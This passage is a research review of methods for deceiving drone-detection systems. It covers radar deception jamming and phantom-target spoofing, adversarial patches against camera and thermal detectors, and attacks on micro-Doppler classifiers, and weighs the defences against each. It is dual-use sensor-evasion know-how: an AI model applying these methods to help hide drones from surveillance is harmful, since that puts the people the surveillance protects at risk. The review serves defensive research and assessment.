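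A false target that starts at the drone's position and drifts away slowly is much harder to detect. If it moves at 2 metres a second relative to the drone, a simple tracker with typical settings, scanning once a second, soon includes the drift in its estimate of the target's speed. The extra prediction error peaks at about 3 metres and then shrinks, which raises the chance of an alarm per scan from 1% to at most 1.4%. After a minute, the track is 120 metres from the drone. The test limits how fast an attacker can move the track, but not how far. An attacker who knows both the measurement noise and the tracker's estimate can do better still. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) shows that such an attacker can cancel the noise and keep the error right at the threshold.

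Several refinements use more than one scan. *Design of false data injection attack on distributed process estimation* (2021) describes a test that adds up $g_k$ over a window. In the example, the drift raises the expected total over ten scans from 10 to about 11 at most, but noise alone typically moves the total by 4.5 in either direction, so the drift would still pass. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) proposes searching the sequence of test values for patterns that chance would not produce. That should expose an attacker who holds every value just below the threshold. There is much less of a pattern to find once the tracker has adopted a gentle drift, because the prediction errors then look random again.

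The motion model makes this harder because drones turn and brake suddenly. A quadcopter that accelerates at 5 metres per second squared ends up 40 metres from its predicted position after four seconds. A rotating radar that detects it only once in that time must tolerate errors of this size or lose the track, and an attacker can exploit the same tolerance. If a false target moves exactly as a drone could, no test based on its positions alone can reject it.

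Exposing the deception requires another measurement that is sensitive to the quantity the attacker has falsified. Delaying a radar echo changes the apparent range but not the direction, so a camera next to the radar would find the real drone on the expected bearing and appear to confirm the false position. A camera some distance to the side would see the drone in a different direction from the reported position. The radar's own Doppler measurement can also help, because if the range is really growing by 2 metres a second, the echo's frequency must shift to match.

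## Laboratory and simulation studies of radar deception

To pass the Doppler check, an attacker has to falsify range and speed together. Experimenters have done this, at least when they knew the radar's signal in advance. Most of their work concerns car radars, which anyone can buy, and only a few simulations cover drone-detection radars. Other researchers leave the radar's measurements alone and attack the neural network that interprets them, but their work provides even less evidence about drones.

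### How a false echo imitates distance and speed

Car radars and some drone detection radars transmit chirps, which are tones whose frequency climbs at a steady rate $S$. While a chirp travels to an object at distance $d$ and back, the transmitter moves on to a higher frequency. The returning echo therefore lags behind it by

$$f_b=\frac{2Sd}{c}.$$

The radar calculates distance from this difference, but a delay unrelated to distance can produce the same difference. If a device receives the chirp and returns a copy one microsecond later, the radar reports an object 150 metres behind the device.

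Speed comes from comparing successive chirps. Between two chirps sent a time $T$ apart, a drone moves too little to change $f_b$ noticeably. It does move enough to shift the echo's phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave arrives. For a radar at 77 gigahertz, half a millimetre of movement shifts the phase by about a quarter of a cycle. The radar converts the phase change $\Delta\varphi$ into a speed:

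$$v=\frac{\lambda\,\Delta\varphi}{4\pi T}.$$

A device that changes the phase by the same amount from one copy of the radar signal to the next looks like a moving object, even if it is standing still.

Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar Systems*, survey this kind of spoofing, which military engineers call deception jamming. They write the signal that reaches the radar as

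$$r(t)=\sum_{i=0}^{N}A_i\,s(t-\tau_i)\,e^{j(2\pi f_i t+\varphi_i)}+\eta(t),$$

where $s$ is the transmitted signal and $\eta$ is noise. The term with $i=0$ is the true echo and the others are false ones. All of them have the same form, with an amplitude $A_i$, a delay $\tau_i$, a Doppler shift $f_i$ and a phase $\varphi_i$. If those four numbers are plausible, nothing in a single false echo gives it away.

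The amplitude of a false echo is easy to get right. A true echo weakens with the fourth power of distance because it travels out and back, while a transmitted copy travels one way and weakens only with the square. Hiding a drone is harder because adding false echoes does not remove the true one, the term with $i=0$. The attacker must also draw the tracker away from the true echo or mask it.

### Phantom cars

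Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, aimed to falsify distance and speed at the same time. They criticised an earlier attack by Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), described in *Who is in Control?*, which spoofed the radar of a self-driving test car from the roadside. That attack imitated speed only by changing the false distance over time, so a radar that measures speed separately, from the phase, could detect the mismatch.

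In their own experiment, one programmable radio acted as the victim radar and another as the attacker. They ran two scenarios, each 15 times. In the first, a car 60 metres ahead appeared to brake as hard as a real car can, and the measured distance fell to zero in about 3.5 seconds. In the second, the car ahead appeared to speed away although its true distance never changed. The measured speeds were very close to the intended ones. The distances varied more, by roughly 5 metres, which is the range resolution of such a narrow-band radar. Range and speed changed together as the laws of motion require, so both phantoms would have passed a test that compares the two.

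The conditions favoured the attacker. Cables 15 metres long connected the two radios, so there was no clutter, no weather and no antenna to point. The radios worked at 1 gigahertz, far below the 76 to 81 gigahertz of current car radars. The attacker knew the victim's waveform, true distance and true speed. The experiment therefore confirms that the signal processing registers a coherent phantom as a target, but gives little indication of how often an attacker on a road would succeed.

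Ordean and Garcia (2022), in *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing*, moved closer to real conditions. They report wireless attacks on production car radars that created several false moving objects at chosen angles, and others that used shaped noise to make real objects disappear. The second result matters more for concealment, because adding a false object leaves the real object's echo in place.

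An attacker must learn an unfamiliar radar's signal before spoofing it. Graff and Humphreys (2023), in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks*, argue that earlier researchers oversimplified the problem by assuming this knowledge. To produce a convincing copy, an attacker needs the timing of each group of chirps, the number of chirps in it, and the start, length, slope and phase of every chirp. Using an ordinary car radar as the receiver makes these harder to measure, because it receives only a small part of the band at any instant (2% of the victim's sweep in their example). The two radars' clocks also drift apart, and their relative motion shifts every frequency.

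Graff and Humphreys then simulated a method that recovers all these values by listening alone. The first reconstruction was smeared in both distance and speed, but after 12 groups of chirps it had sharpened to a clear peak, with half its power within about half a metre of range. The simulated victim radar applied a random phase code to its chirps, but it repeated the same code in every group, and the listener recovered it. The study simulated only the listening, not the transmission of false echoes, and included one reflector and no traffic.

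An attacker's ignorance of the waveform is thus weaker protection than it may seem. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) covers later attacks on car radars that work without prior knowledge, such as MadRadar, as well as mmSpoof, which uses a reflecting array. A device that alters and reflects the radar's own signal doesn't need to predict what the radar will transmit next.

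### How much carries over to surveillance radar

The principle behind the car experiments also applies to surveillance radar, since it came from military radar. Calatrava and colleagues trace its modern form to the 1990s, when digital memories became fast enough to record a radar pulse, change its delay or Doppler shift, and replay it almost perfectly. Slowly pulling a track away from a drone is also an old technique, known as range gate pull-off. However, the success rates from car experiments don't carry over, because surveillance radars differ from car radars in several important ways.

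A delay alone does not change the direction in which a false target appears. To create a target elsewhere in the sky, the attacker must match the radar's scanning pattern and transmit while the beam points in that direction. Some drone detection radars have no such pattern. In *Urban Bird-Drone Classification with Synthetic Micro-Doppler Spectrograms*, White, Jahangir and colleagues (2023) used two "staring" radars, which illuminate a whole sector continuously and form all their receiving beams at once.

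Those radars also combine 4,096 pulses, over about half a second, into each speed measurement. A false target has to keep its phase correct throughout that time. Otherwise, its energy spreads over many frequencies and the target fades, as Calatrava and colleagues explain for pulse-Doppler radars in general.

Attackers also have more time to record a fixed radar than one on a car. A car passes within seconds, while a radar at an airport or power plant transmits from the same place for years, and anyone nearby can record it. This probably offsets some of the advantage the defender gains from a less common design.

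Ilioudis, Clemente and Soraghan (2019) come closest to the drone case in *Understanding the potential of Self-Protection Jamming on board of miniature UAVs*. They point out that makers of drone detection radars assume a passive target, and ask what a small drone could do if it carried equipment that returned altered copies of the radar's signal. It might mask its rotor signature with a broader spread of Doppler shifts, or create false drone targets that appear to have spinning blades.

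A ghost needs a believable micro-Doppler signature, so the team compared two ways of calculating one. The first was a detailed three-dimensional model of a propeller blade, built from 59 small facets on each side of the rotor. The second was a short formula that treats the blade as a simple rotating shape and requires only the number of blades, their length and their speed. At 10 gigahertz and a range of 500 metres, the two patterns differed visibly, and only the formula's was perfectly symmetrical.

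The second simulation used settings modelled on a commercial drone surveillance radar that works at about 1.3 gigahertz, and the two signatures looked nearly alike. Small differences in brightness remained, but similar differences appear when the blades start from another position, so the radar couldn't use them to reject the ghost. On this evidence, a crude imitation may be enough to deceive a long-wavelength radar.

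Ilioudis and colleagues simulated only the blades of a hovering drone. They built no hardware and tested no classifier or tracker. An attacker who misjudged the timing of the pulses would produce targets that jump about, and a tracker would reject them.

White and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how accurately a deceiver must imitate a drone's radar signature. They created synthetic signatures to train a classifier rather than deceive one, but the two tasks are similar. A network trained on their best synthetic signatures classified real recordings of birds and drones with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for one trained on real signatures. The synthetic signatures worked this well only because the team used motor speeds recorded in flight. Simpler assumptions, such as four rotors turning at one constant speed, made the classifier less reliable.

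A quadcopter steers by changing the speeds of its rotors, and a good radar can sometimes separate the signals from all four. A defender could test whether changes in the rotor lines match the drone's manoeuvres. An attacker could imitate those changes too, but that would take more effort and a better method than the crude formula.

### Making the signal unpredictable

Radar engineers can respond by varying the waveform at random, so that the radar can distinguish a true echo, which always matches what it has just transmitted, from a forged one based on what the attacker expected.

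*BlueFMCW* (Moon, Park and Kim, 2020) divides each chirp into 32 pieces and transmits them in a random order. A real object returns every piece after the same delay, so the frequency difference $f_b$ stays constant. If a false signal follows the usual order, the difference jumps with every piece, and the false object's energy scatters across the spectrum instead of forming a peak. The radar then uses the transmission order to sort the received pieces back into one long chirp, which preserves the full range resolution that earlier hopping schemes lost.

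The team simulated a radar observing one object 25 metres away while one to ten other radars transmitted false signals. With ordinary chirps, the object's peak was typically about 2 decibels (1.6 times) stronger than the strongest false peak. With random hopping, the median margin rose to about 19 decibels (80 times). A poorly chosen sweep, which let the false energy fall on only two frequencies instead of 131, reduced that margin by 7 decibels.

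Hopping spreads the false energy out but does not remove it, so the background noise rises. Moon and colleagues consider this less serious than a ghost object, which is reasonable for a car radar because other cars reflect strongly. A drone detection radar has less margin for noise. Rahman and Robertson found propeller echoes 20 to 40 decibels weaker than the echo of the drone's body, so leftover interference 19 decibels below the body echo could still hide them. The ghost object would be gone, but the radar might no longer be able to tell the real drone from a bird.

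A device that repeats each piece of the radar signal as it arrives, with a slight extra delay, preserves the random order without needing to know it. It can only create false targets farther away than itself, because it cannot copy a signal it hasn't received. To create a nearer target, it must predict the signal. Calatrava and colleagues report that pull-off, which moves the apparent target outward, still works against radars that change frequency or pulse timing at random, while the inward version is much more vulnerable to these changes. Random waveforms therefore protect best against false targets closer to the radar than the attacker's transmitter, and poorly against an approaching drone that makes itself look farther away.

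Randomisation also complicates signal processing. Calatrava and colleagues warn that it can disturb the coherence between pulses and produce spurious responses around each target. Methods that repair the damage either require heavy computation or add a fixed structure to the signal, which an attacker might learn. A drone's rotor signature emerges only when the radar combines many pulses coherently, so disturbing that coherence would weaken the measurement designers most need. Komissarov and Wool add that a random phase on each chirp would defeat their speed spoofing, but would require extra circuitry and introduce another source of phase error. They note that the frequency-hopping proposals had so far been tested only in simulation.

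### Challenge and response

A radar can also detect attacks with a challenge-and-response scheme, in which it skips a transmission at an unpredictable moment but keeps listening. Real echoes stop during the gap, while a transmitter that follows a learned schedule continues, revealing the attack and its approximate direction.

Skipping pulses at irregular intervals catches attackers who rely on prediction or react too slowly to fall silent in time. Like frequency hopping, it misses the simple repeater, which transmits only what it receives and so goes quiet when the radar does. Skipping one pulse in a hundred loses only 1% of the transmitted energy, but at that rate an attack that lasts a few seconds may end before the radar has collected enough evidence. Irregular gaps can also leave artefacts in the spectrogram that the classifier uses.

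Komissarov and Wool suggest a cheaper check based on a similar principle. Their attacking radio listened to the first chirps in each group before transmitting, so the victim radar received a few weak echoes followed by many strong ones. A radar could look for that jump in signal strength. However, fading and weather changes can produce a similar jump, and an attacker who already knew the timing would not need to listen each time.

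### Receivers at several places

Comparing positions from two separate radars can expose a fast repeater on the drone itself, which randomness and traps do little to counter. For example, two radars might be one kilometre apart, with a drone 1,300 metres from each. If the drone returns every signal with an extra delay worth 500 metres, both radars report it at 1,800 metres, each along its own line of sight. Those lines diverge beyond the drone, so the two reported positions are 385 metres apart and cannot both belong to a single object.

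The drone's false signals also help the defender by acting as a beacon, because the two radars' lines of sight still cross at the drone. If the radars measure direction well, they can ignore the distances and calculate the drone's true position from the bearings.

Calatrava and colleagues describe a second clue, the correlation between an echo's fluctuations at widely separated receivers. A real aircraft reflects differently in different directions, so the fluctuations of its echo are only weakly correlated, while copies from one transmitter fluctuate together. Software can measure this correlation without first locating the target.

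These checks need more sites, precise timing between them and considerable computation. The software must also match detections across sites, which is difficult when there are many birds or false targets. Using several receivers does not guarantee protection either. Calatrava and colleagues cite work on cooperative deception, in which attackers infer the layout of a radar network and send each radar a false echo that is consistent with the others. The proposed countermeasure is to add receivers that never transmit. Attackers cannot find these by listening, so they cannot easily calculate what each one should receive.

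None of these defences rejects a decoy that carries a radar reflector. For that, the radar depends on its classifier.

### What the classifier has to tell apart

If a radar analyses slices of time shorter than one rotor rotation, each blade appears as a brief flash. If the slices are longer, the flashes merge into parallel lines on both sides of the drone body's Doppler shift. The radars used by White and colleagues produce these lines, because a rotor that turns 100 times a second completes 56 rotations within one of their measurements. The four rotors of a quadcopter seldom turn at exactly the same speed, so each line may split into as many as four.

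Birds produce no such lines, so the lines are excellent for telling drones from birds, although they are often not visible. White and colleagues flew two large drones with blades about 20 centimetres long, close to the radar's wavelength, and the blades reflected strongly. They also flew a popular quarter-kilogram model with 6-centimetre blades, which was less likely to show clear lines and so looked more like a bird on radar.

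The Birmingham thesis *Data-driven classification approaches for radar bird-drone surveillance* compares how well a neural network classifies drones with and without visible rotor lines. It uses 564 drone flights and 932 bird tracks recorded over the city at ranges of up to 5 kilometres. The network correctly classified more than 98% of drones with visible rotor lines and about 90% of those without. The second figure is surprisingly high, so the network must have used other differences between birds and drones, perhaps in how they move. A pilot may find it easier to imitate a bird in these other ways than to hide a rotor.

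Classifiers can also mistake birds for drones. The University of Birmingham's *Drone surveillance* page gives an accuracy of 92.5% for a related classifier, which labelled 5.4% of bird spectrograms as drones. At that rate, a thousand bird spectrograms would produce 54 false alarms.

*Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) reports that the propellers of fixed-wing drones give weaker and steadier radar signatures than the rotors of multicopters. A fixed-wing drone with a small propeller therefore looks more like a bird to a radar than a multicopter does, whatever its paint or shape.

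### Bird-like drones

A drone that flaps its wings needs no propeller. Kang, Forstén and colleagues (2024), in *Millimeter Wave Radar Measurements*, pointed a 60-gigahertz radar at small drones and a "bionic" bird, a machine that flaps its wings. They focused on the motion of the parts rather than the materials, and reported differences between rotating propellers and flapping wings.

Even if radar can distinguish a flapping machine from a quadcopter, this may not help the defender, because a classifier with only the classes "quadcopter" and "bird" will probably label the machine a bird. Distinguishing a mechanical bird from a live one is harder. A motor may beat the wings more evenly, and live birds alternate between flapping and gliding in ways that a simple machine does not, but a few seconds of observation at long range might not reveal either difference.

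*Machine learning classification of drones, birds, and bird-like drones* (Nucum, 2025) treats bird-like drones as a separate class. Nucum first modelled the micro-Doppler signatures of quadcopters, birds and bird-like drones mathematically, and used the models to generate synthetic spectrograms for training four kinds of classifier, including a neural network. Nucum then collected real radar recordings and images of all three in flight to test a system that combines radar and camera classifications. The separate class is sensible because a network limited to "drone" and "bird" has no category for an object that flies like neither. It does not solve the problem of new designs that resemble none of the training examples.

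Operators have some control over a drone's radar signature, and they can also use it to make the drone identifiable. *μDopplerTag* (2026) proposes tags that mark a drone's micro-Doppler signature so that a neural network can recognise a cooperating aircraft. Radar could then identify friendly drones without a radio broadcast. A defender who relied on such tags would have to consider whether someone could copy them.

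### Classifiers under noise and under attack

*Feature-Level Robustness of Physics-Guided Micro-Doppler Descriptors* (Mustafa, Liaquat and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers against noise using 77-gigahertz radar recordings. The data included 44 spectrograms of drones, 56 of birds and 19 of plain metal reflectors. The study used two classifiers simpler than a neural network, along with five hand-designed features. These features measure, for example, how much energy lies away from the target's main motion and how evenly the energy spreads over time and frequency.

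Both classifiers reached 91.6% accuracy on the clean recordings. When the team added random noise ten times as strong as the signal, accuracy fell to 78% for one classifier and 83% for the other. Disturbing the phase by 10 degrees reduced accuracy only to 91% and 88%. The gradual decline is encouraging, since features that summarise a whole spectrogram don't fail completely when parts of it become unreliable. But the study used only 119 spectrograms, and accuracy on the clean data varied by 6 to 10 percentage points between subsets, so small differences mean little.

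The noise was also random. An adversarial example uses the same amount of change far more efficiently, because an optimiser chooses it. For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, the attacker searches for a small alteration $\delta$ that makes the network's error $L$ as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\;L(x+\delta,\,y)\quad\text{with}\quad|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon\ \text{for every value } i.$$

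The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the alteration small, and in a white-box attack the network's gradients guide the search.

In *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024) applied this method to radar spectrograms. The work is an early result about small networks, first presented in 2022. The data were 1,752 recordings of people doing six activities, including walking, drinking and falling, and contained no drones. The team trained two networks of different design and attacked both.

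| Input and training | Network A, clean | Network A, attacked | Network B, clean | Network B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, standard training | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Spectrogram, adversarial training | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Spectrogram, adversarial training and time shifts | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Cadence diagram, standard training | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.27 |
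| Cadence diagram, adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

After standard training, both networks misclassified every attacked test recording. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked examples with their correct labels, restored only part of the accuracy. Used on its own, it also made both networks less accurate on clean recordings.

Changing the input to a cadence-velocity diagram helped much more. This diagram is produced by applying a second Fourier transform to a spectrogram, along the time axis. It shows how often motion at each speed recurs but discards the phase, which encodes when the motion happened. With this input and adversarial training, both networks kept an accuracy of about 0.80 under attack, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. The comparison isn't exact, because the same limit on $\varepsilon$ may not represent the same physical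 change in the two kinds of input. Still, the approach should suit drones, whose rotors repeat the same motion many times a second.

Czerkawski and colleagues also tested whether the examples transfer, by crafting them against one network and feeding them to the other. With spectrograms and standard training, accuracy fell to 0.39 for network A and 0.41 for network B. With cadence diagrams, accuracy rarely fell below 0.80. Both networks were trained on the same recordings, which helps an attack to transfer. An outsider would seldom have the manufacturer's training data.

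The team also found errors that can occur without an attacker. Shifting a recording by a fraction of a second, at the least favourable moment, reduced accuracy from 0.86 to 0.76 for one network and from 0.89 to 0.77 for the other. When the team shifted the Doppler frequencies of a person picking up an object, both networks labelled the recording as walking with high confidence. They had learned to associate walking with overall speed and made little use of the pattern of the limbs. A drone classifier could learn a similar shortcut, for example that slow, wandering targets are birds. A pilot who knew nothing about neural networks could then defeat it by flying slowly and wandering.

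The attack is much further from practical use. Czerkawski and colleagues changed the numbers in a stored file, including values that no real signal could change independently. Neighbouring columns of a spectrogram come from overlapping stretches of the same echo, so a transmitter that alters one column also alters the next. The transmitter would also have to add its signal to the echo in the right phase while the drone moves, without feedback on the result. An attacker with that much control over the radar's input could transmit a bird's signature instead.

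No comparable test on a radar classifier for drones appears to have been published. The nearest is *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), which reports a successful over-the-air attack on detectors that analyse a drone's radio transmissions rather than radar echoes. The result suggests that distance and noise do not always protect a neural network from a crafted signal. Timing makes a radar harder to attack than a radio receiver, because the radar generates the signal itself and records when it was sent.

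## Experiments on cameras and thermal imagers

An attack on a camera's neural network needs no transmitter or precise timing. Anything painted on an object appears in the picture, so researchers can test adversarial patches on real objects much more easily than false radar echoes. However, in most experiments they hide cars from overhead cameras, and in some they hide people. Few experiments address hiding a drone from a camera on the ground, which is the most important case for drone detection.

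### How a pattern changes a detector's score

To see why a pattern can change the score that an object detector gives a candidate box, imagine a network with only one layer. It multiplies the brightness $x_i$ of each of $n$ pixels by a learned weight $w_i$, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$z=b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i x_i,\qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

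A score of 0.9 corresponds to a total $z$ of 2.2 and a threshold of 0.5 to a total of 0, so an attacker has to lower the total by 2.2 to hide a drone that scores 0.9. An optimised pattern changes every pixel in the direction that lowers the total. If all the weights have about the same size $w$ and each pixel changes by $\varepsilon$, the total falls by $n\varepsilon w$. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by only $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon w$. The optimised pattern has about 32 times the effect of a random one with 1,000 pixels, but only four times the effect with 16 pixels, where it also lowers the total by much less.

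Real detectors have many layers, so the influence of one pixel depends on the others, but the same principle applies. An attacker can also raise the total, so that the detector reports a bird or a piece of cloud as a drone. The success rates below are all for hiding objects, and there is much less evidence on creating false detections.

### From screen to print

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used full access to a YOLOv3 model to attack it. The model was trained to detect cars from above. They measured its performance by mean average precision, which is 100% for a perfect detector and is lowered by missed objects, false detections and badly placed boxes. Digitally adding a pattern to the car's roof in the images reduced this score from 56% to 6%, and adding patterns to the ground around the car reduced it to 7%.

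Random patterns in the same places reduced it to 20% and 27%. Woo and Lee attribute the loss of performance mainly to optimisation, but by this measure random patterns account for more than half of it. Optimisation made a bigger difference to the detector's confidence, which fell by 73% with the optimised roof pattern and by 29% with the random one.

For the physical test, the paper gives the average score with a printed pattern divided by the average score without one. Cameras filmed the cars from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park. On the street, roof patterns reduced the scores to between 20% and 34% of their normal level. Ground patterns, which had reduced confidence most on screen, reduced the scores only to 43% and 75%, probably because a roof pattern moves with the car, while a ground pattern works only if the car is in the right place.

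These figures don't show how many cars the detector missed. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss a car that normally scores 0.9 if 30% of its score remained (0.27), but would still report it if 75% remained (0.68). The table of physical results also credits an earlier experiment by Du, Chen and colleagues (2022), so the measurements may not be new.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, looked more closely at what an attack loses when it is printed. They measured which colours a particular printer could reproduce and optimised patterns within that range. They then placed the patterns on simulated vehicles and tested them on 11 models, using an ordinary decal of the same size for comparison.

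The optimised pattern fooled the four object detectors in only 3% to 7% of cases, and the ordinary decal did so in 1% to 5%. Optimisation added no more than 2.6 percentage points on any detector. Some segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, were far more vulnerable. Optimisation added 60 points on one of them but less than two on another.

Limiting the colours weakened the attack on some models and strengthened it on others, so it was not the main obstacle. A stricter set of limits, which also removed fine detail and kept the pattern close to an ordinary design, reduced the attack's success rate on one segmentation model from 4.2% to 0.1%.

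Making one pattern work on many images was also difficult. When the team optimised a separate pattern for each of 24 images, the patterns hid the vehicle every time, even within the printing limits. A single printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same images. Success on one chosen image is therefore weak evidence that a pattern would hide a moving object.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed their pattern and photographed it on model cars, at distances scaled to represent heights of about 20 to 50 metres. The pattern failed in all 21 photographs. With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%, slightly above the 12% predicted by simulation. The test therefore shows that the printed pattern was not highly effective, but not that printing weakened the attack.

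### Distance, angle, light and motion

In the simulation, the pattern's success rate against one segmentation model fell from 69% at heights of 19 to 30 metres to 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The camera's settings imply that the two-metre pattern was still about 25 pixels wide at the greater heights. A drone usually takes up far fewer pixels. In an example from Brewczyński and colleagues, a camera with a three-degree field of view observes a 30-centimetre drone at 2 kilometres, which would make the whole drone about six pixels wide in a high-definition picture. At the same zoom, the drone would have to come within about 440 metres to be 25 pixels wide, and any patch on it would be smaller.

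A camera averages the colours within each pixel, so the fine detail of a pattern disappears first. A row of six pixels can show at most three pairs of light and dark stripes. An attacker can use larger shapes, but these leave fewer ways to influence the network.

The simulated pattern's success also depended on viewing angle, falling from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of directly overhead to zero beyond 60 degrees. If a drone with a flat pattern on its underside flies towards a ground camera at a height of 100 metres, the angle is still 84 degrees at a distance of one kilometre, so the camera sees the pattern almost edge-on. The angle falls below 60 degrees only when the drone is within about 170 metres horizontally. Patterns on the sides would be visible earlier, but a quadcopter has little flat surface there.

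Light had a smaller effect in the simulation, where success ranged from 11% in the evening to 17% in the morning. Woo and Lee's results for real cars varied more. In the car park, a roof pattern reduced the score to 21% of its original value in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in direct sun, although the cars also differed. Motion had a modest effect on the street, where the patterns reduced the score to 29% and 34% for moving cars, compared with 20% to 29% for parked ones. A drone also tilts and vibrates, which should make a pattern less reliable.

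Printed patterns can still work outdoors if they are large and close. Tom's Hardware's *California scientists' FlyTrap attack on DJI drones demonstrated* describes a patterned umbrella that researchers at the University of California, Irvine, used to lure drones that were following a person. The pattern fooled the drones' own tracking software, not a drone detection system, and the umbrella presumably filled much more of the picture than a distant drone would.

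### Thermal patches

A thermal imager records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit. This radiation depends on their temperature and material, so printed colours have little effect on it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, built patches with areas that appear warmer or cooler and tested them on people, starting with fixed patches at distances of 2 to 8 metres. The fixed patches hid people in 94% of cases indoors, 82% among vegetation and 53% in urban scenes. Indoors, the success rate fell from 98% at 2 metres to 90% at 8 metres.

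Patches designed for one type of background worked better against that background but worse against others. One designed for vegetation succeeded in 91% of cases among vegetation and 31% in urban scenes. The team therefore built an electrically controlled patch that could switch patterns. It succeeded in 82% of cases among vegetation and 56% in urban scenes. Both results are below the 91.55% figure for switchable patches in the paper's abstract.

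The attack's success also depended heavily on the detector. In digital tests, a pattern optimised against YOLOv5 fooled that model in 81% of cases but the newer YOLOv8 in only 24%. An attacker who optimises a pattern against the wrong model may therefore gain little.

These results probably apply poorly to drones. The areas of the switchable patch differed by only 2 to 3 °C in the thermal image. This difference can matter on a person in front of a warm wall, but a flying drone may appear at least 60 °C warmer than a clear sky, and a pattern inside its outline would leave most of that contrast. Trees or buildings behind the drone would make conditions more favourable for the attacker.

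### Tests with drones as the target

In *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Quaranta (2025) trained three versions of YOLO on about 4,000 drone images and tested adversarial patterns against them on 100 others. Ten patches from earlier research, made to hide aircraft or people or to fool image classifiers, had little effect. Patterns optimised against the drone detectors and applied digitally to the drone's whole visible surface worked much better. The table gives the percentage of drones that each detector still found.

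| Pattern on the drone | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 91 | 91 |
| Plain white | 69 | 66 | 82 |
| Random noise | 62 | 68 | 74 |
| Best pattern made against another version | 44 | 42 | 54 |
| Best pattern made against the same version | 33 | 37 | 38 |

The optimised patterns clearly did more than change the drone's appearance, although plain white or random noise accounts for roughly a third to a half of the largest drop. The patterns also transferred fairly well between versions, so an attacker might not need the exact model. But all three versions belong to the same family and Quaranta trained them on the same drone images, which makes transfer easier.

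The test conditions favoured the attacker in other ways. Quaranta chose the 100 images by hand to exclude drones too small for a pattern to matter, although drones usually look small in surveillance footage. The software also placed each pattern exactly within the drone's outline, and the test left out the effects of printing, blur and changing light. The thesis includes a live-video experiment but describes its results only qualitatively.

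Quaranta also counted an attack as successful if the detector's confidence fell below a chosen threshold. For one pattern, success rose from 66% at a threshold of 0.5 to 100% at 0.9. Some unaltered drones would presumably also score below 0.9, so the 100% figure overstates the pattern's effect. The comparison still shows that an operator who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms from birds makes attacks easier, because they have to lower the detector's confidence by less.

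### RAND's assessment of feasibility

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) assessed whether adversarial attacks would work in a military operation. Their report for the US research organisation RAND, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies.

The main evidence on cameras comes from an experiment in which a drone filmed a Jeep in open country from heights of up to 120 metres. The researchers had full knowledge of the three detection models. In digital tests, their adversarial patches reduced detection almost to zero. In the real footage, printed patches disrupted detection at low heights, sometimes making a model report the Jeep as two objects, but stopped working above about 30 metres. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch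 Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* also describes printed patches in a desert and probably covers the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as independent support.

The 30-metre limit isn't universal, since Woo and Lee report lower scores at 40 and 60 metres. The limit depends on patch size, camera resolution and whether the researchers count lower scores or missed objects. The more general finding, that a patch fails once the camera can no longer resolve it, agrees with the simulations.

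Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a very successful patch would not hide a vehicle for long. If a patch worked in 99% of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

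Occasional detections help only if the software connects them into a track. The RAND report describes how an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in 5.6 seconds and discarded the tracking history each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A patch that merely makes a drone's label keep changing could similarly disrupt a tracker that discards its history with each new label.

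Keeping the model secret offered little protection in another RAND experiment. The team altered every pixel of the images given to a small classifier that was normally 73% accurate. Accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the model, and to 18% when the attacker had neither its design nor training data. The difficulty for an attacker was therefore mostly physical. RAND's pessimism about patches seems justified for distant drones, but its report covers neither decoys nor drones close to the camera.

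### Removing and detecting patches

One way to defend a detector is to remove the adversarial patch from the image before the detector runs. *Model Agnostic Defense against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) treats the patch as an obstruction in front of an object and trains a network to remove it. The network needs no examples of adversarial patches and works with any detector. The paper reports that this defense significantly reduced attack success in digital and physical tests for drone-mounted cameras.

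This approach relies on enough of the object remaining visible around the patch. If a pattern covers the whole drone, as in Quaranta's tests, the software might replace the drone with sky and so hide it from the detector. It would be safer to raise an alarm whenever the software finds a suspicious pattern. Woo and Lee cite a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues (2025) in which accuracy in locating patches was not a reliable measure of how well a defence protects the detector. A fair test has to measure how many objects the detector finds after the defence is applied.

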